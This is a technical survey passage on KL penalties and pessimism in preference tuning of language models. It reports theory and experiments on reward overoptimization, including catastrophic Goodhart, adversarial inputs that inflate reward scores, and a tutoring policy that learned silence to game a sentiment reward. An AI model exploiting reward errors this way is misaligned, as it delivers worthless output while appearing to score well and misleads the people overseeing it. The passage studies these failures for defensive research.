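If developers can collect new comparisons, π_ref has to provide coverage only at the start. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyze DPO with a fresh batch of comparisons from the current policy in each round. Their policies have the form π_ref·exp(θ·φ), up to normalization, with features φ and weights θ. They measure coverage by the ratio of the features' variation under the target policy to their variation under the data-generating policy, in the direction where this ratio is largest. C_R is the largest value this ratio can take when the data-generating policy's weights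 are within distance R of the target policy's.

A first batch of order C_R comparisons is enough to bring the weights closer to the target. Policies in this smaller region cover the target better, so the next batch is more informative. Theorem 3.2 shows that the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. To estimate the weights to within ε, offline DPO needs at least order C_R/ε² comparisons, while the on-policy version needs about

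max( R²/ε², C_R·log(R/ε) ),

ignoring other logarithms and the number of features. For R = 7, C_R = e⁷ ≈ 1,100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 110,000 comparisons offline and 4,900 on-policy.

The theorem assumes that some θ gives the target exactly, that the target's features vary in every direction, and that the judge's preferences follow the true reward. A biased judge would lead the policy to a biased target. C_R also depends on the unknown target, so developers cannot calculate it in advance. The improvement comes from the new comparisons, because the KL penalty toward π_ref is the same in both versions.

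Coverage can start out good and deteriorate during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) studies policy gradient training, which improves the policy through many small steps, and constructs a problem where the base model's coverage coefficient is at most 6 but coverage worsens even as the reward rises. Reaching and keeping a reward within ε of the optimum takes a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε, with or without a KL penalty to the base model. This is a failure of optimization, separate from any error in the reward. Kim and colleagues avoid it by assuming that each round finds the exact best fit to its batch.

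The paper's remedy is to reset the reference policy during training. But a calculation by Kim and colleagues shows that resets weaken the protection against reward errors. If every round uses the previous round's policy as its reference and the same learned reward, K rounds at strength β produce the softmax policy for strength β/K. Ten rounds at β = 1 are therefore equivalent to one at β = 0.1. In the four-response problem with the wrong fit, the resulting policy gives the worthless response about 60% of the time.

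## Reward errors with heavy tails and reference policies that are themselves uncertain

Coverage conditions limit how far a learned policy can move onto responses that π_ref rarely gives. Trusting the KL penalty also requires two other assumptions. Most of the upper bounds so far require reward errors to be bounded, and all the arguments depend on it being safe to stay close to π_ref. Either assumption can fail no matter how many preference labels the developers collect.

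### Errors with thin tails

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, points out that most reward models have no upper limit on their scores, because their last layer outputs an unrestricted number. A bound for such models has to depend on how quickly large errors become rare. The usual condition is that the errors are sub-Gaussian with scale σ, meaning that

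log E_ref[exp(λ(e − ē))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ,

where ē is the average error under π_ref. Normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ satisfy this with equality. Since only differences between scores matter, we can set ē to zero. The variational formula then gives, for any number b > 0,

overstatement of π ≤ b·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + σ²/(2b).

The right-hand side is smallest at b = σ/√(2·KL), where it becomes

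overstatement of π ≤ σ·√(2·KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

Mroueh states the result for the reward, but the same proof works for the error. If the error is at most A in absolute value, we can set σ = A, which gives the earlier bound for bounded errors.

Suppose the errors are normal with σ = 0.3, all responses are equally good, and β = 0.1. The learner's policy then reaches a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) = 4.5. Its learned reward rises by 0.3·√9 = 0.9, which is entirely error, and the penalty offsets 0.45 of that. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the inequality with an exact result for the softmax policy, in which the gain in learned reward equals β times the sum of the reverse and forward KL divergences. Both are 4.5 here, so the gain is again 0.9. This result needs no assumption about tails, but it does not separate real improvement from error.

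At the best β, the general regret argument gives a bound of at most 2σ·√(2·KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref)), which does not improve with the dataset size n if σ is fixed. If σ fell as 1/√n, the KL penalty would have a single-policy guarantee at the usual rate, with the KL divergence of π⋆ from π_ref in place of its coverage coefficient. But maximum likelihood controls the mean squared error, and σ can be much larger than the typical error. For example, if the error is 1 on a response with probability 1/(2n) and 0 elsewhere, going from n = 100 to n = 1,000,000 reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.07 to 0.0007, but reduces the smallest σ that satisfies the definition only from 0.31 to 0.19. For large n, σ² is about 1/(2 log(2n)), so the bound again falls only at the slow logarithmic rate.

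For errors with somewhat thicker tails, which Mroueh's paper calls sub-gamma, the bound on the overstatement gains a term and becomes σ·√(2·KL) + c·KL, where c is a second scale parameter. If β is above c, the overstatement can exceed the KL penalty by only a bounded amount. If β is below c, the overstatement can grow faster than the penalty, as it does when the chance of an error above t falls as e^(−t/c). Such a tail still counts as light by the usual definition, so light tails alone do not make every β safe.

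### Catastrophic Goodhart

An error has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. The exponential average E_ref[exp(e/β)] is then infinite for every β, and so is the worst remainder under a KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the learned reward has a heavy upper tail under π_ref and a finite average, then for any M and ε > 0 there is a policy whose average learned reward exceeds M and whose KL divergence from π_ref is below ε.

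To build this policy, choose a high threshold t and a number c. Scale up the probabilities of all responses that score above t, by the same factor, until together they have probability c/t, and scale the others down to make room. The high-scoring responses each contribute more than t, so they add at least about c to the average. For large t, the KL divergence is at most about

(c/t)·log(1/P(score above t under π_ref)).

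When the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero. The score depends only on the finished response, so the policy's token probabilities follow from its response probabilities.

The table applies this with c = 10 to an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t above 1. The figures are direct calculations.

| t | Probability above t under π_ref | Probability above t under the new policy | Rise in average error | KL divergence | C^π |
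|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 14.8 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 15.0 | 0.020 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

Replacing 10 with 1,000 would multiply the rise in error by about a hundred, and a larger t would still bring the divergence as close to zero as we like, so no β prevents the rise.

More preference labels would not remove the problem. If additional data made every error a hundred times smaller, the probability of an error above t would become 1/(100t)³. This tail is still heavy, so the exponential average would still be infinite. Errors from a badly designed reward might not shrink at all.

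Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the *true* reward has light tails under π_ref, a policy with a small enough KL divergence gains almost nothing in true reward. Together, the two results show that a policy can have an enormous learned reward with almost no improvement in true reward. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

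"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome. In the second row of the table, the policy behaves like π_ref 99.9% of the time, so if true rewards lie between 0 and 1, it can lose at most about 0.001 relative to π_ref. But in the four-response problem, training made the model clearly worse than π_ref. With heavy-tailed errors, the training run is wasted, but it does serious damage only if some overrated responses are so harmful that giving them one time in a thousand matters.

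The theorem also proves only that such policies exist. With a heavy-tailed reward, the regularized objective has no maximum, so the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, in which case the true reward might grow too. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the learned reward is very high, a policy at the target can raise it further by giving up some real quality, which lowers the KL divergence and leaves room for more extreme errors.

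A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online version of the result, objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme responses to learn from them, and that developers could then easily spot such large rewards. The post had said it was potentially impossible to detect such a policy from its behavior, and its authors changed "impossible" to "difficult." They remain concerned that future training methods might be more opaque, or might produce policies that can pursue high rewards in situations not encountered in training.

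### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had generated, a test closer to how developers use reward models. Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous.

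Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring inputs with a method designed for finding adversarial prompts. The best sequence scored about 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. The theorem's construction would be a very poor strategy here, because a policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

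This is reasonable evidence that these models did not have the problem, though it can't rule the problem out. In the table above, an error above 100 has probability 10⁻⁶, so a sample of 16,000 responses would have about a 1.6% chance of containing one. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, because a large error can cancel a large true reward.

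Light tails do not guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has no upper limit, the errors are independent of it, and both have light tails, then the true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. The tails must also be thin enough for an optimal policy to exist at small β, so exponential tails are excluded. But they regard independence as unrealistic. Suppose the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error has standard deviation 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from responses with a true reward of at most 1. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why other researchers have found overoptimization with apparently light-tailed reward models.

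### Bounded rewards and stronger divergences

Clipping the scores removes the heavy tail, since a bounded reward can't have one, and Kwa and colleagues agree that bounded or light-tailed rewards prevent catastrophic Goodhart. Even without clipping, a language model with a limited response length has only finitely many possible responses, so its scores are always strictly bounded. The theorem is still a good approximation if the scores follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values.

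Clipping makes the worst remainder finite, but not necessarily small. If the errors in the table are capped at 10, the largest error has probability 0.001 under π_ref. With β = 1, the worst remainder is then at least 10 − log(1,000) ≈ 3.1, although the average error under π_ref is only about 1.5. With a cap of 100, the worst remainder is at least 86. A lower cap is safer, but it also removes differences among the best responses. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, where clipping the reward would remove the incentive to make very large gains larger or very large losses smaller.

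Even a low cap does not help with the four-response problem, where all the rewards already lie between 0 and 1. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), a paper on choosing among several sampled answers, uses learned rewards between 0 and 1 but still estimates, for each prompt, how many responses score close to 1. It bases this estimate on the gap between each score and the maximum, since squeezing scores into a fixed range doesn't remove the information in their upper tail.

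Another option is a divergence that grows faster than KL with the density ratio, such as chi-squared. In the table, C^π rises as the KL divergence falls, so a chi-squared penalty would rule out these policies. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument requires only a finite mean squared error, which an error with tail 1/t³ has. The argument fails if the variance is infinite. With a tail of 1/t^1.5, for example, the same construction brings C^π down to 1 while the average error still rises, so a chi-squared penalty offers no protection.

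Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = log( average under π of (π/π_ref)^(α−1) )/(α − 1).

D_α equals log C^π at α = 2 and approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. For tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), any fixed limit on D_α provably also limits the rise in average reward, by a quantity that grows roughly as D_α^(1/θ). This condition includes heavy tails with θ below 1, but not power laws such as 1/t³. The theorem rules out unlimited inflation, but it is less useful for showing that the inflation is small, because the bound stays well above zero even when the divergence is zero.

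Zhang and colleagues also show that best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from π_ref and keeps the highest-scoring one, limits the problem because no response can become more than n times as likely as it was under π_ref. For the error in the table, best-of-100 raises the average error by about 4.8 with a KL divergence of at most 3.6, while the constructed policy raises it by 15 with a divergence of 0.02. KL alone evidently doesn't determine how much error a policy can exploit, and limiting the density ratio helps. The online post also suggests capping this ratio.

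Zhang and colleagues had to make rewards artificially heavy-tailed for one of their experiments, because common open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. For now, heavy tails are mainly a concern for rewards tied to real-world outcomes, such as financial returns, and for inputs designed to fool the reward model.

### A reference policy that only imitates a trusted one

The second assumption concerns π_ref, which developers want the trained policy to stay near because it behaves roughly like the people whose text or demonstrations it learned from. But the KL penalty measures the policy's distance to π_ref, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can be very different from its distance to those people.

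A tuned policy can be close to π_ref in KL divergence and still be far from the trusted person π_ref was trained to imitate, even when π_ref is close to that person. Suppose the person never takes some action, but π_ref gives it probability 1%. The divergence that imitation training tries to reduce, KL(person ‖ π_ref), is only 0.01. If the tuned policy is identical to π_ref, KL(tuned ‖ π_ref) is zero, but KL(tuned ‖ person) is infinite. Even a policy that always takes the action has a divergence of only 4.6 from π_ref.

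Their main argument has four premises:

1. In a new situation, a careful imitator doesn't know what the person would do, so it must give some probability to actions that the person would never take.
2. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them much more likely.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, such as "search for whatever earns the most."
4. A good imitator favors simple explanations of its data, so it will be especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior.

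If nearly maximizing an imperfect reward is dangerous, then the dangerous policies are among those that π_ref does not exclude.

Cohen and colleagues make this precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that gives every computable explanation of its data a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the explanation's length in bits. Any explanation of the person's behavior can be altered by adding a clause that switches to a reward-seeking policy once some event E occurs. If E has never happened, both versions fit the past equally well, so the data cannot reduce the altered version's weight relative to the original. If the clause adds Δ bits, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's prediction after E goes to the reward-seeking policy. When a policy makes up a fraction w of π_ref's prediction, its KL divergence from π_ref is at most log(1/w), no matter how long it runs. For Δ =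 20 this bound is about 14 nats, so at β = 0.1 the total penalty for switching permanently is at most about 1.4.

Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 bounds the required KL divergence from above in terms of the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the reward, the event and one further number that depends on the target reward, plus a constant. The amount of training data doesn't appear in this bound. More demonstrations can make simple events less likely to be new, but they prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions after training on enormous datasets. Preference labels wouldn't help either, because they improve the reward model but don't change π_ref.

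The theorem is hard to apply to a real model. Solomonoff induction is not computable, and the lengths in the bound depend on the programming language. If the added clause needed 100 bits, the limit on KL divergence would be 69 nats (units based on natural logarithms). That would be loose in many applications, though DPO reached the same divergence in one of Song and colleagues' experiments. Premise 3 also assumes the learner can find a nearly optimal policy.

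A different divergence would not obviously solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, which measures the largest change in the probability of any event, is worse than KL. A policy that maximizes reward under a limit on this distance raises the probability of only the reward-maximizing actions, even if π_ref copies the person perfectly. Chi-squared would penalize the switch much more heavily than KL does, since C^π can be as high as 1/w, but it would penalize equally rare good behavior just as heavily.

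### An experiment in which the policy learned silence

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The Mixtral-8x7B base model wrote the student's lines and also served as π_ref. The reward was the positive sentiment of each student reply, scored from 0 to 1 by another model, and each conversation ended at 256 tokens. They found a fixed per-token penalty hard to tune because it no longer constrained the learner once it found a rewarding strategy, while a stronger penalty prevented learning. They therefore limited the policy's total KL divergence from π_ref to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

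With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. Much of the policy's KL divergence came at the start, while it established the pattern. After that, continued silence was likely under π_ref and added almost no divergence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the policy moved in the same direction with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of transcript comparisons and better than the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%.

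A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to adopt a behavior that π_ref shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so they infer that the policy was further from real teachers than from π_ref. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They also found that when conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, silence became no less frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Developers who look at KL per token could therefore miss a permanent change in behavior that adds to the total KL only once.

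The experiment supports the claim that a learner can use a small KL budget to lock a model into simple behavior. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test premise 3, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The reward was also crude, and scoring empty replies zero would have removed this particular exploit.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose making the reference policy itself pessimistic. The policy, which imitates a person, keeps a set of plausible explanations of that person's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, rather than averaging over all explanations. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the policy asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall.

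Suppose the imitator has two plausible models of the person. The first has weight 99% and predicts that the person always takes a safe action. The second has weight 1% and predicts a harmful action 2% of the time. The weighted average of the two gives the harmful action probability 0.0002, so a policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of 8.5 nats from the average. Taking the minimum of the two models' probabilities for each action instead gives the harmful action probability zero, which makes that policy's divergence infinite. The safe action keeps a probability of 0.98, and the imitator asks for help the other 2% of the time.

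If the set contains the true model of the person, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the person. Cohen and colleagues show how to choose the set so that it always contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. This resembles the earlier use of confidence sets for rewards, but the uncertainty here is about the reference policy.

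Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to rely on it where the outcome could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble includes all the relevant possibilities. The method also needs people to answer requests for help, although these become rarer over time. It may also prevent a model from finding good strategies that no person would try.

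In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a reader suggested looking at high-level summaries of a policy's outputs. A conversation in which the teacher never speaks may add little to the KL penalty at each token, but a summary of it would look strange. The reader noted that someone would have to test whether a model gives such summaries a low probability.

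## Tests on language models

The theorems describe the worst case, and real training might never come close to it. Checking this requires a stand-in for the true reward. Researchers have used a larger reward model, a language model that compares pairs of answers, and questions whose answers are either right or wrong.

### A KL penalty compared with stopping early

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called its scores the gold reward. It labeled 100,000 comparisons of a policy's own responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, then trained policies against the proxies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. As the KL divergence from the initial policy grew, the gold reward rose and then fell. With d = √KL,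 the curve was close to

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d),

where a and b are fitted constants. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their policies could move further before the gold reward began to fall.

One set of runs varied the strength of the KL penalty while keeping the policy and the proxy reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same regardless of the penalty. The penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, as stopping training early would.

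The penalty raised the learned reward at any given KL divergence. This is expected in theory, because a softmax policy has the highest learned reward of all policies at the same KL divergence from π_ref, and the penalty steers training towards that policy. But the gold reward did not measurably improve, so the extra learned reward was essentially all error. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other reinforcement learning experiments for this reason.

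Huang and colleagues cite this result as evidence that a KL penalty is too weak to provide pessimism. The result fits that view but does not establish it, because Gao and colleagues tested no other divergence, and a chi-squared penalty might also have behaved like early stopping. They varied the number of comparisons only with the penalty set to zero, so it is unclear whether the penalty would help more when data are scarce. They also warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO discourages large changes from a recent version of the policy, so even the runs without a KL penalty had some regularization.

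A penalty that only imitates early stopping can still be useful, because developers can't see the gold reward and so don't know when to stop. Barla and colleagues point out that the loss on held-out comparisons is an unreliable signal because it is only loosely related to the quality of the model's responses. Training with neither a penalty nor early stopping can leave the model far worse than π_ref, as it did in the language model experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues.

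*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward and found that the same formula also describes DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Deriving the loss from a KL-regularized objective therefore does not prevent the rise and fall. Correcting for response length changed the win rate at a given KL divergence, but did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

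### χPO and DPO on a summarization task

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. The reference policy was Pythia-1b, a model of about a billion parameters already trained on example summaries. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's summaries beat a baseline. The table gives the mean win rate and standard error over three random seeds. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

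| Setting | DPO win rate (%) | χPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05, one epoch | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 |
| β = 0.05, two epochs | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 56.1 ± 0.6 |
| β = 0.05, four epochs | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 48.0 ± 1.6 |
| β = 0.005, one epoch | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 50.6 ± 1.6 |
| β = 0.005, two epochs | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 52.8 ± 2.3 |
| β = 0.005, four epochs | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |

The first row shows the usual setting for DPO, where the difference of 0.7 points is well within the error. It is also the best setting for both methods, so a developer who tried all six settings and kept the best would have gained almost nothing from χPO. The large differences appear when β is too small or training goes on too long. χPO's advantage in this experiment is that poor settings do less harm, although it still lost 8.5 points with four epochs at β = 0.05.

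The theory assumes that training finds the exact optimum of the loss, so training for more epochs should bring an experiment closer to it. DPO's good result after one epoch may partly depend on stopping before that optimum. When Huang and colleagues measured the win rate every 250 steps, DPO peaked after about half an epoch and then declined, while χPO kept improving and leveled off during the second epoch.

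Comparing the methods at equal β favors χPO, because the same β gives it a stronger penalty. χPO's link function, z + log z, has slope 1 + 1/z, while DPO's, log z, has slope 1/z. Raising a response's density ratio slightly above z therefore takes a reward increase 1 + z times as large under χPO, which is twice as large at a ratio of 1 and 11 times at a ratio of 10. Consistent with this, χPO's measured KL divergence from π_ref was much smaller at the same β.

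Comparing across rows avoids part of this problem. By the same formula, χPO at β = 0.005 has a weaker penalty than DPO at β = 0.05 for density ratios below 9 and a stronger one above 9. χPO scored about 5 points lower than DPO after one epoch but 13.6 points higher after four. It was therefore more stable in long training even though its penalty was weaker near π_ref. This is better evidence that the shape of the penalty matters, not just its overall strength.

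The learning rate could also affect the comparison. Huang and colleagues used the same one for both methods for fairness, but a shared value can suit one better than the other. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026) trained models of several sizes on a dense grid of DPO settings. They found that the best learning rate changes with model size and that good settings for one training dataset do not carry over to another. A result at two values of β on one small model may therefore not hold for larger models or other tasks.

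It is also unclear how much the KL penalty contributed to DPO's collapse. Song and colleagues showed that an offline loss can let a policy drift very far from π_ref, and two-stage RLHF might have kept it closer. A win rate of 0.5% suggests that the summaries were badly broken, which could happen even if no poorly covered summary had a high learned reward. In this experiment, Huang and colleagues also tried the softened link function described earlier, so some of the χPO scores may not come from the exact method in their theorem.

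The χPO paper calls its evaluation preliminary, and it assumes poor coverage instead of varying it. χPO's guarantee also assumes that the compared responses are sampled from π_ref, but the TL;DR comparisons come from Stiennon and colleagues, and Pythia wrote none of the summaries. χPO did well even though the data violated this assumption. A more direct test would train χPO and DPO on comparisons between summaries sampled from π_ref, remove increasing amounts of one kind of summary from the data, and check whether the gap between the methods grows.

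### Choosing among samples

Developers can also optimize a learned reward without further training, by generating several responses and choosing one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* compares best-of-N sampling with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which approximately samples from the chi-squared policy.

The algorithm first draws N responses and scores them, then uses the scores to find a threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) over the sample equals 1. (This β is twice the one used elsewhere in this report, because the paper halves the divergence.) Each term in the average is an estimate of that response's density ratio. The algorithm uses these estimates in the accept-or-reject sampling described earlier, and returns one additional draw if it accepts none.

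Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error under π_ref. With rewards between 0 and R, and N at least of order R/β up to a logarithm, Theorem 4.1 bounds the regret against any π⋆ by a constant times

√(C^(π⋆)·ε²) + β·C^(π⋆) + ε²/β.

These terms have the same form as those in the χPO theorem, but the reward error can have any cause. At the best β, the total is of order √(C^(π⋆)·ε²). The paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

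For best-of-N, once N is large enough, the bound is a constant times

R·C^(π⋆)·log(R/ε)/N + √(N·ε²).

The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises because it is also more likely to contain a bad response with a high score. Even with the best N, the regret is of order (C^(π⋆)·ε²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithms and taking R = 1. If C^(π⋆)·ε² is 0.001, this is 0.1, compared with 0.03 for the chi-squared algorithm. A matching lower bound shows that best-of-N can do this badly as ε shrinks. Best-of-N reaches the chi-squared algorithm's faster rate only if the worst-case density ratio of π⋆ is also small.

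Direct calculation shows the same trade-off in the four-response problem with n = 100 and the wrong reward. Best-of-N returns the worthless response whenever it appears in the sample. Its regret against the safe response is lowest at N = 7, where it is 0.02, and rises to 0.20 at N = 100 and 0.50 at N = 1,000. With the chi-squared policy, drawing more samples only makes the approximation to that policy more accurate, and the regret stays near 0.01 at β = 0.1 in the notation used here.

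The experiments used questions with checkable answers from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) and MATH (harder mathematics problems), along with four existing reward models. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over π_ref for one base model, Phi-3-Mini. Best-of-N used 8,192 samples.

| Task | Method | OASST (1.4B) | GEMMA-RM (2B) | LLAMA-RM (3B) | ARMO-RM (7B) |
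|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Chi-squared | 0.9 ± 0.9 | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |
| GSM8K | Best-of-N | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
| MMLU | Chi-squared | −0.7 ± 4.8 | 14.3 ± 5.2 | 24.5 ± 5.6 | 21.1 ± 5.6 |
| MMLU | Best-of-N | −5.6 ± 5.5 | 7.6 ± 6.1 | 25.4 ± 6.1 | 16.2 ± 6.4 |
| MATH | Chi-squared | 3.4 ± 3.8 | 18.4 ± 4.0 | 41.5 ± 4.3 | 26.7 ± 4.0 |
| MATH | Best-of-N | 3.3 ± 4.0 | 15.4 ± 4.3 | 41.7 ± 4.4 | 21.7 ± 4.2 |

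Chi-squared scored higher in eight of the twelve comparisons, but only one difference is clearly larger than the error, the one on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where best-of-N lowered accuracy below π_ref's. The comparison also favored chi-squared, because the paper reports chi-squared's result at the best β but kept N fixed for best-of-N. On this task, best-of-N improved accuracy at small N but lost the gain as N grew, so a smaller N would have avoided at least part of the loss.

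*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* suggests that right-or-wrong tasks are unusually favorable to best-of-N. Suppose π_ref answers correctly with probability p, and the comparison policy is π_ref restricted to correct answers. Every correct answer then has a density ratio of 1/p, so the average and worst-case ratios are equal, and in theory a well-chosen N is nearly optimal. A larger difference might appear if graders also scored the reasoning behind each answer. This explanation is plausible but has not been tested.

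These experiments did not test a KL-regularized policy. They show that a chi-squared penalty can prevent the damage from searching too hard against a weak reward model, but a KL penalty might have prevented it too. Coverage differed between questions and between base models, but nobody controlled it.

### An ensemble with the same KL penalty

Barla and colleagues ran a larger-scale test of Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), which estimates uncertainty from disagreement between models. PEPO divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the language model on each. Training uses a slightly modified DPO loss, under which the same choices imply smaller reward gaps. PEPO adjusts the resulting policies' implicit rewards for the constants that comparisons leave undetermined, then gives each response its lowest reward across the ensemble.

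The final policy maximizes this lowest reward minus the usual KL penalty. This is a practical version of the method from the four-response problem, where cautious rewards made the KL penalty safe. If one member gives a response a reward of 1 and another gives it 0, PEPO uses 0. At β = 0.1, the response's weight relative to π_ref is then 1, whereas a reward of 1 would make it about 22,000.

Sampling exactly from PEPO's policy takes a lot of compute. PEPO draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on how far the other members agree. The number of draws needed is inversely proportional to the total agreement. With an agreement of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, it may need about 30 draws. Barla and colleagues therefore also use a token-by-token approximation that takes less compute.

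PEPO has a proven single-policy guarantee when each response has its own reward, and the guarantee does not require knowing which model generated the comparisons. In experiments, PEPO improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and for Yi-34B. It also outperformed χPO and DPO with a fine-tuning loss, though its lead narrowed when π_ref had generated the comparisons.

Theory predicts the narrower lead, because χPO's guarantee assumes that the data come from π_ref and PEPO's does not. This experiment is unusual because it changes the source of the data instead of just assuming poor coverage. However, this also changes the quality of the responses, which could affect the methods differently. PEPO's inventors also ran the comparison, and an independent group might have tuned χPO more successfully.

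The improvement over DPO is evidence that adding pessimism to a KL penalty can help, though an ensemble might improve a model for other reasons, such as averaging out noise in training. Disagreement among the ensemble's members also can't reveal errors they share. All members start from the same π_ref, so they may extrapolate in the same wrong way to responses outside their training data, and even the lowest of their rewards would then be too high.

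### Changing the penalty or the judge

A stronger KL penalty can prevent improvement in practice as well as in theory. *ARMOR* (2026) studied continued reinforcement learning at the stage where overoptimization sets in, using the best model so far as the reference policy. Raising β to 1.0 stalled learning, which the paper attributes to the penalty applying equally to helpful and unhelpful changes. The same problem arises with the easy prompt in Proposition A.1. But β = 1.0 was a deliberate stress test, so the result is weak evidence about moderate penalties, and the experiment did not vary coverage.

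Developers have mostly kept the KL penalty despite its weak guarantee. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that it is the most popular regularizer in RLHF implementations as of 2026, and that alternatives often disappear in the next generation of models. Developers may have kept it partly because they tune β, stop training early and collect new comparisons, all of which reduce the need for pessimism. In the χPO experiment, there was also little difference between the penalties at their best settings. However, the KL penalty's popularity is weak evidence that it is safe, because developers may not notice errors on rare responses.

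Whether preference tuning appears to improve a model can depend on the benchmark. *LSC-DPO* (2026) re-evaluated publicly released versions of Llama3-8B that other researchers had trained with several preference-tuning methods. On two versions of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, all of them scored below the starting model. The same models had scored above it on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. Answer length is one known cause of such discrepancies, because preference tuning can make answers longer and some judges give long answers higher scores. When benchmarks give conflicting results about whether tuning helped at all, a difference of a few points between two penalties on one benchmark is weak evidence that either is better.
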